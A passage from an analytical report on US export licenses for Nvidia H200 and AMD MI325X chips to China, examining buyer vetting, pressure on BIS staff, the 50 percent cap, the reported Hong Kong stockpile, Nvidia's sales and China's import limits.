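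The Times also found two of New Matrix's main owners in the Chinese corporate records of companies connected to Li Bin and the private equity firm he founded, Wise Road, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2024, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. This is an inference from the ownership records and from how little other information exists about the company. 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, also treats it as an inference and notes that no government has confirmed it. New Matrix did not respond to the Times.

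New Matrix was supposed to take physical possession of some of the most tightly controlled goods the United States exports, but BIS has not publicly identified any site where the company would receive them. An empty registered office does not prove that a company is fake, because a young manufacturer might operate elsewhere. These findings also do not show that anyone diverted a chip.

Brian Mast, the committee's chair, called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies", which goes further than the evidence. The committee's own documents say only that public reports have raised questions about the risk of diversion through Maginfra, New Matrix and a third company, Aivres Systems, all of which appeared on several Nvidia applications.

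Links to a blacklisted firm did not automatically disqualify these companies. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but in November 2025 it suspended that change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Even if the change had been in force, it would have covered New Matrix only if Wise Road or another listed firm owned at least half of the company, which the Times did not report. The January rule's requirements on customer screening and physical security concern the ultimate consignee, so a company that only assembles servers for someone else could also fall outside them.

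The Times found ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers at other approved companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either Nvidia or the Commerce Department was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the license terms.

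BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Those figures do not show how New Matrix passed its review. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, repeated the company's argument that China's military had no reason to rely on American technology, and added that Beijing strictly limited H200 imports. He may be right, but his statement does not identify New Matrix's owners.

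Buyer screening has the worst public record of any safeguard in the rule. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. If they gave the same rating to Baidu and to a firm with no visible office, the rating was of little use to BIS.

### Pressure on BIS staff

On the day the committee released the records, a news report suggested why weak applications might have succeeded. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* says that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, writes that two of them said Kessler told staff in some cases to approve exports over other departments' objections.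 Stanciuc's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the account, and its article contains no response from Kessler or BIS.

Overruling another department can be proper. The State, Defense and Energy Departments may review license applications alongside Commerce, and they often disagree. A Commerce official chairs the committee that first settles such disputes, and a department that loses can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. The published summaries of The Information's account do not allege that Kessler discouraged departments from appealing or told staff to ignore specific evidence about a buyer, either of which would be more damaging.

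BIS told CNBC that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". This does not contradict the allegation, since BIS can consult other agencies and then approve a license they oppose. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny."

Nvidia said in its defense that review and licensing had taken more than half a year. But BIS issued every approval in the released records within about five months of Trump's announcement, so Nvidia was probably also counting steps after approval.

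The account may not explain any of the approvals in the records. In November, The Information described pressure "in recent months," but the records end on May 11. BIS may have approved more chips since then but has not published a later total.

### Whether the approvals fit under the 50 percent cap

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, saw the records as a sign of restraint because BIS had approved only about one chip in four. But the 50 percent cap could have kept approvals that low without strict vetting of buyers, since nobody has suggested that half of American sales came close to 3.4 million.

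Outsiders cannot easily check compliance with the cap. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the applicant reports its own American shipments to BIS. BIS does not publish those figures. If all 879,868 approved chips were H200s, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least twice as many, or 1,759,736, for American use. Of the two best public estimates of those shipments, one is above that number and the other is below it.

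| Basis | H200s shipped for US use | Cap | Approvals compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS estimate | 1,700,000 | 850,000 | 29,868 above |
| Break-even | 1,759,736 | 879,868 | Equal |
| McGuire's assumption | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 120,132 below |

Some of the approved chips were AMD's, however, and the MI325X has its own cap. CNAS put that cap at the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s. An MI325X has 1.32 times the TPP of an H200, so this is roughly 30,000 chips. The two caps together would then allow about 880,000 chips, almost exactly the number BIS approved. The match may be a coincidence, since CNAS worked from rounded estimates. But the numbers would also match if BIS had approved licenses until it reached the caps, and the low approval rate would then be little evidence of how carefully it examined the buyers.

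The approvals probably complied with the cap. The CNAS figure covers sales only to the end of 2025, and later American sales raised the limit. If the cap applies to each license separately, as one reading of the rule allows, the approvals would be well within it. On the stricter reading, the CNAS estimate left little room for more approvals in May, and any large approvals since then would need matching growth in American sales. BIS could settle the question by publishing the shipment figures that Nvidia and AMD gave it.

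### Laboratory tests and American supply

Some H200s had reached China by July, so an American laboratory should have tested samples from those shipments. There is no public record of which laboratories tested them or what they found. Nobody has reported a chip that exceeded its stated performance. That was never the main danger, because Nvidia has little reason to misstate the specifications of a chip it sells worldwide.

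The rule relies on the exporter's own certifications to protect American supply. BIS has not released them, and no public evidence shows that an American customer lost an order because of a licensed sale.

The size of the requests casts doubt on how much the promise restrained exporters. They applied to sell China about twice as many chips as CNAS estimated Nvidia had ever shipped for American use, when memory and advanced packaging were scarce. BIS approved a quarter of the chips requested, which reduced the possible strain on supply more than the certifications did. Low deliveries reduced it further, although chips Nvidia had already built for China could still have displaced production for other customers. The Times of AI article cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November.

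### Remote access

Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together received approval for 268,000 chips. All three rent out computing power, so who their customers are matters more than who owns the chips. The companies screen those customers themselves, under what BIS calls "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures".

BIS has not published any applicant's list of remote users, and there is no public evidence that it has audited one. Nobody has publicly documented a barred customer using licensed H200s either. Few chips have been delivered, so there has been little opportunity for misuse.

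For data centers outside China that serve Chinese companies, the November rule requires a license above the equivalent of about 758 H200s. Alibaba's chips also needed a license, and its approval alone covers about 99 times that amount, so much depends on the terms of each license and on whether BIS can enforce them.

The new rule also requires exporters and overseas data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, as BIS explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A similar duty for sales inside China would have made the connections between New Matrix's owners and Wise Road harder to overlook.

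### Checks after delivery

The January rule requires no inspection after export. BIS has the right to check an exporter's certifications, but its officers can visit a site in China only if China's commerce ministry cooperates. A surprise inspection of an Alibaba data center is therefore unrealistic.

BIS also has limited staff for these checks. At a House hearing on July 14, 2026, Kessler described the bureau's enforcement unit as overburdened and defended a request for a $215 million budget increase, according to Legis1. The officers hired in 2026 should help, but they monitor US exports worldwide. Neither BIS nor Nvidia has published the results of any inspection of an H200 delivered to China under these licenses.

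## How Beijing responded and how many chips arrived

By late October 2026, Nvidia had sold at most $3.3 billion of licensed H200s to China. That is perhaps 110,000 chips, about an eighth of the number of H200-class chips BIS had approved by May. China's government appears to have been the main obstacle until November, when Nvidia itself stopped shipping.

### From the announcement to the first deliveries

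When President Trump announced the sales on December 8, 2025, he said President Xi Jinping had "responded positively." China's Foreign Ministry said the next day that it favored cooperation that benefits both countries, but did not say whether Chinese companies could buy the chips.

Most of what is known about China's policy since then comes from unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported on December 9 that regulators planned to make buyers explain why domestic chips would not meet their needs. On January 14, the day before BIS's rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told customs agents not to let the H200 into the country, and that officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. By the end of the month, Reuters was reporting that China had conditionally approved ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than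 400,000 H200s.

No chips had been delivered under those approvals by May, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to favor Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

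The first sizable deliveries came in the summer. The Financial Times reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which reportedly control the imports, did not respond to Reuters' questions about them in November. In public, Chinese officials have mostly criticized the American restrictions. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on November 13 that China opposes the abuse of export controls, and on December 3 that its position had not changed, according to the state-run Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026).

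No published Chinese order confirms the reported limits. But several news organizations described similar limits over ten months, and Nvidia's low sales are consistent with them.

### Why China limits a chip its companies want

One official concern is security. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location, and claims that Nvidia's chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of one. Congress is considering location tracking as a safeguard against smuggling, but that would give Chinese regulators a better reason to distrust the chips.

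Chinese officials also do not want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off, as it did with the H20 for three months in 2025. That July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the administration's main domestic argument for the sales on television, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack." The Financial Times later reported that the remarks had offended senior Chinese officials and contributed to their campaign against the H20.

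The third motive is to support Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which need customers in order to improve their products and software. Reuters reported in November 2025, a month before the H200 decision, that China had told state-funded data center projects to use only domestic AI chips.

Chinese AI companies have more immediate needs. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. One person gave Reuters that figure for AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers probably wouldn't pay such prices if Huawei's chips were an adequate substitute.

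The reported distinction between training and inference is a compromise between these interests. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and Huawei's less reliable software makes this much harder. Inference is easier to split among smaller groups of chips and to move to another supplier. By allowing some H200s for training and reserving inference for domestic chips, the government can help its AI developers and still leave Huawei a large market.

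### Two permits and the role of Hong Kong

A Chinese company needs permission from both governments to buy these chips. BIS must license the export, and the NDRC must approve the purchase, which it reportedly does case by case. Neither approval binds the other government, so a company could have a US license for 100,000 chips and Chinese permission to import 10,000.

The Financial Times gave a similar account in August, reporting that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that Beijing wanted most of them kept outside the mainland, with regulators directing buyers toward Hong Kong. The 100,000 figure cannot be the limit for every company, because the records released by Congress show approval for 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

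BIS stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate destination in December 2020, so an H200 sent there needs the same license as one sent to Shanghai. But Hong Kong remains a separate customs territory from the mainland, so a chip can count as an export to China under US law without having passed through mainland customs.

This arrangement has clear advantages for Beijing, although officials have not explained it publicly. Engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen could train models remotely on chips in Hong Kong, while mainland data centers continued to buy from Huawei. The arrangement would also keep American hardware out of mainland facilities, which addresses part of the security concern.

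The practical difficulty is electricity. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H200 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip, so 600,000 H200s would draw about 765 megawatts before cooling. Running them for a year would take 6.7 terawatt-hours, around 15 percent of the roughly 45 terawatt-hours that Hong Kong uses annually. The city could power some of the chips, but it could not quickly find room and electricity for all of them.

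American rules also complicate a later move to the mainland. If a chip went to a different user there, BIS would treat the move as a transfer within China, for which it still presumes denial. If the same company kept the chip, whether it could move it would depend on the terms of its license.

### How many chips Nvidia sold

On July 14, 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far." He called the number of chips "trivial", and his statement covered both the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

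Nvidia's reported H200 sales to China grew during 2026. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, before the H200 decision, the company sold about $50 million of H20s, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. In February 2026, Nvidia said it had not yet earned anything from H200s in China. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress said H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of the quarter's $89 billion in data center revenue. In November, she put the figure for the following quarter at $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of data center revenue of $107.6 billion.

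| Quarter ending | Licensed chip sales to China | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About $50 million (H20) | 0.1% |
| January 2026 | No H200 revenue | 0% |
| April 2026 | No H200 deliveries reported | 0% |
| July 2026 | Less than $890 million | Less than 1% |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2.2% |

Nvidia did not say how many chips these sales represent. At an illustrative $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, compared with 96,000 at $25,000 or 60,000 at $40,000. Sales in the previous quarter would add fewer than 30,000 chips at the middle price, and probably far fewer, since Kessler testified less than two weeks before that quarter ended.

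This roughly matches the reported deliveries. Reuters wrote in November that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, so six to eight such companies would account for most of the revenue. Some of the chips Nvidia sold may also have stayed in Hong Kong.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

In the same Reuters story, two people familiar with the matter gave a much larger number, saying that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than five times Nvidia's total reported sales to China under the licenses.

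The most likely explanation is that Nvidia had not sold most of them. The Financial Times had reported in August that the company was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, though the published summary does not give their location. If Nvidia moved those chips to Hong Kong after mid-July, Kessler's testimony, Nvidia's revenue and the Reuters figure could all be correct. The stockpile and the chips already sold would also fit within the 879,868 that BIS had approved.

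The 600,000 figure may also be wrong, since it comes from two unnamed people and Nvidia did not comment. More troublingly, some of the chips may have reached Hong Kong without a license, which would put them outside Kessler's count of licensed shipments. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had been shipped through intermediaries and indirect routes, but nobody has reported that the stockpile arrived that way. BIS could resolve the question by publishing how many chips exporters have shipped under each license.

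On November 17, Kress told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress was interim chief executive at the time because Jensen Huang had resigned the week before; he returned later that month. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story.

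The halt may have had more to do with Washington than with Beijing. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) described the new management as clearly more cautious about China than Huang had been. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that on the day of the call, Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. But Nvidia had left China out of its forecasts in August too, citing geopolitical uncertainty, and then sold $2.4 billion there, so the forecast alone would not have shown that sales were over.

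### AMD's sales

Much less is publicly known about how many of AMD's MI325X chips, if any, have reached China. AMD reported about $390 million in Chinese sales of the MI308 for the last quarter of 2025, but the MI308 is a weaker chip, comparable to the H20, and falls outside the tariff's two bands. Reuters reported in July that a unit of the telecommunications company ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to receive US approval to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips.

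### How much duty the government collected

The government does not appear to have published the amount of duty it has collected on chips bound for China. Nvidia's revenue gives a rough estimate, if importers declared the chips at their sale price:

- Quarter to October 2026: $2.4 billion × 25 percent = $600 million
- Quarter to July 2026: less than $890 million × 25 percent = less than $223 million

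The duty would total between $600 million and about $820 million. If China had taken all 879,868 approved chips at $30,000 each, the duty would have been about $6.6 billion.

The stockpile could make this estimate much too low, because importers owe the duty when chips enter the United States, whether or not anyone in China buys them. If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were unsold and had taken the required route through the United States, they would have added $3 billion in duty at a declared value of $20,000 each, or $4.5 billion at $30,000. The highest total would then be about $5.3 billion.

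The lower range seems more likely for the sales Nvidia has reported, but it does not explain the stockpile. To send those chips by the route the rule requires, Nvidia would have had to pay billions of dollars it could not reclaim, on chips China had not agreed to admit. But chips shipped straight from Taiwan do not qualify for case-by-case review. If the Reuters figure is right, either the US government has collected far more than Nvidia's reported sales would account for, or many of the chips did not follow the required route.

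### Whether the sales keep China dependent

The administration argued that H200 sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology and take customers from Huawei. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October.

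Those orders also weaken the case for selling the H200. The ordered cards run Nvidia's CUDA software, so they would keep developers accustomed to it without giving China a more powerful chip. But the orders may not lead to deliveries, since Chinese regulators could block these imports as well.

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen, although estimates of that share measure different things. Huang told investors that it had dropped from 95 percent to zero, but Nvidia has since sold H200s there. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia supplied about 55 percent of the roughly 4 million AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. Huawei shipped about 812,000, or 20 percent, presumably including models weaker than its 910C. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) argues that the H200 arrived too late because domestic chips already dominated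 the market.

That judgment underrates the H200 as a source of computing power. CNAS had projected that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, or about 97,500 a quarter. If Nvidia sold 80,000 in the quarter to October, it supplied about four-fifths as much computing power as the domestic industry was expected to produce in that time. Sales on that scale could matter a great deal to a few developers, even if they did little to stop Huawei's business from growing.

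China would probably have limited its purchases even without BIS's conditions. Washington began allowing H20 sales again in July 2025, but Kress said in Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025) that large orders "never materialized" in the following quarter, which she blamed on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Beijing's reported order on state-funded data centers also came before the H200 decision.

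It is harder to know what China would have done if the United States had never restricted the chips. The Chinese government was already subsidizing domestic chipmakers before 2022, yet Nvidia dominated the market. The American bans gave Chinese companies a reason to adopt Huawei's chips, and lifting one ban did not remove that reason. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, told the Global Times that further curbs could speed up domestic innovation. China's own import limits also serve to encourage that innovation, so the H200 sales could keep China dependent on American chips only to the extent that Beijing allowed the sales.
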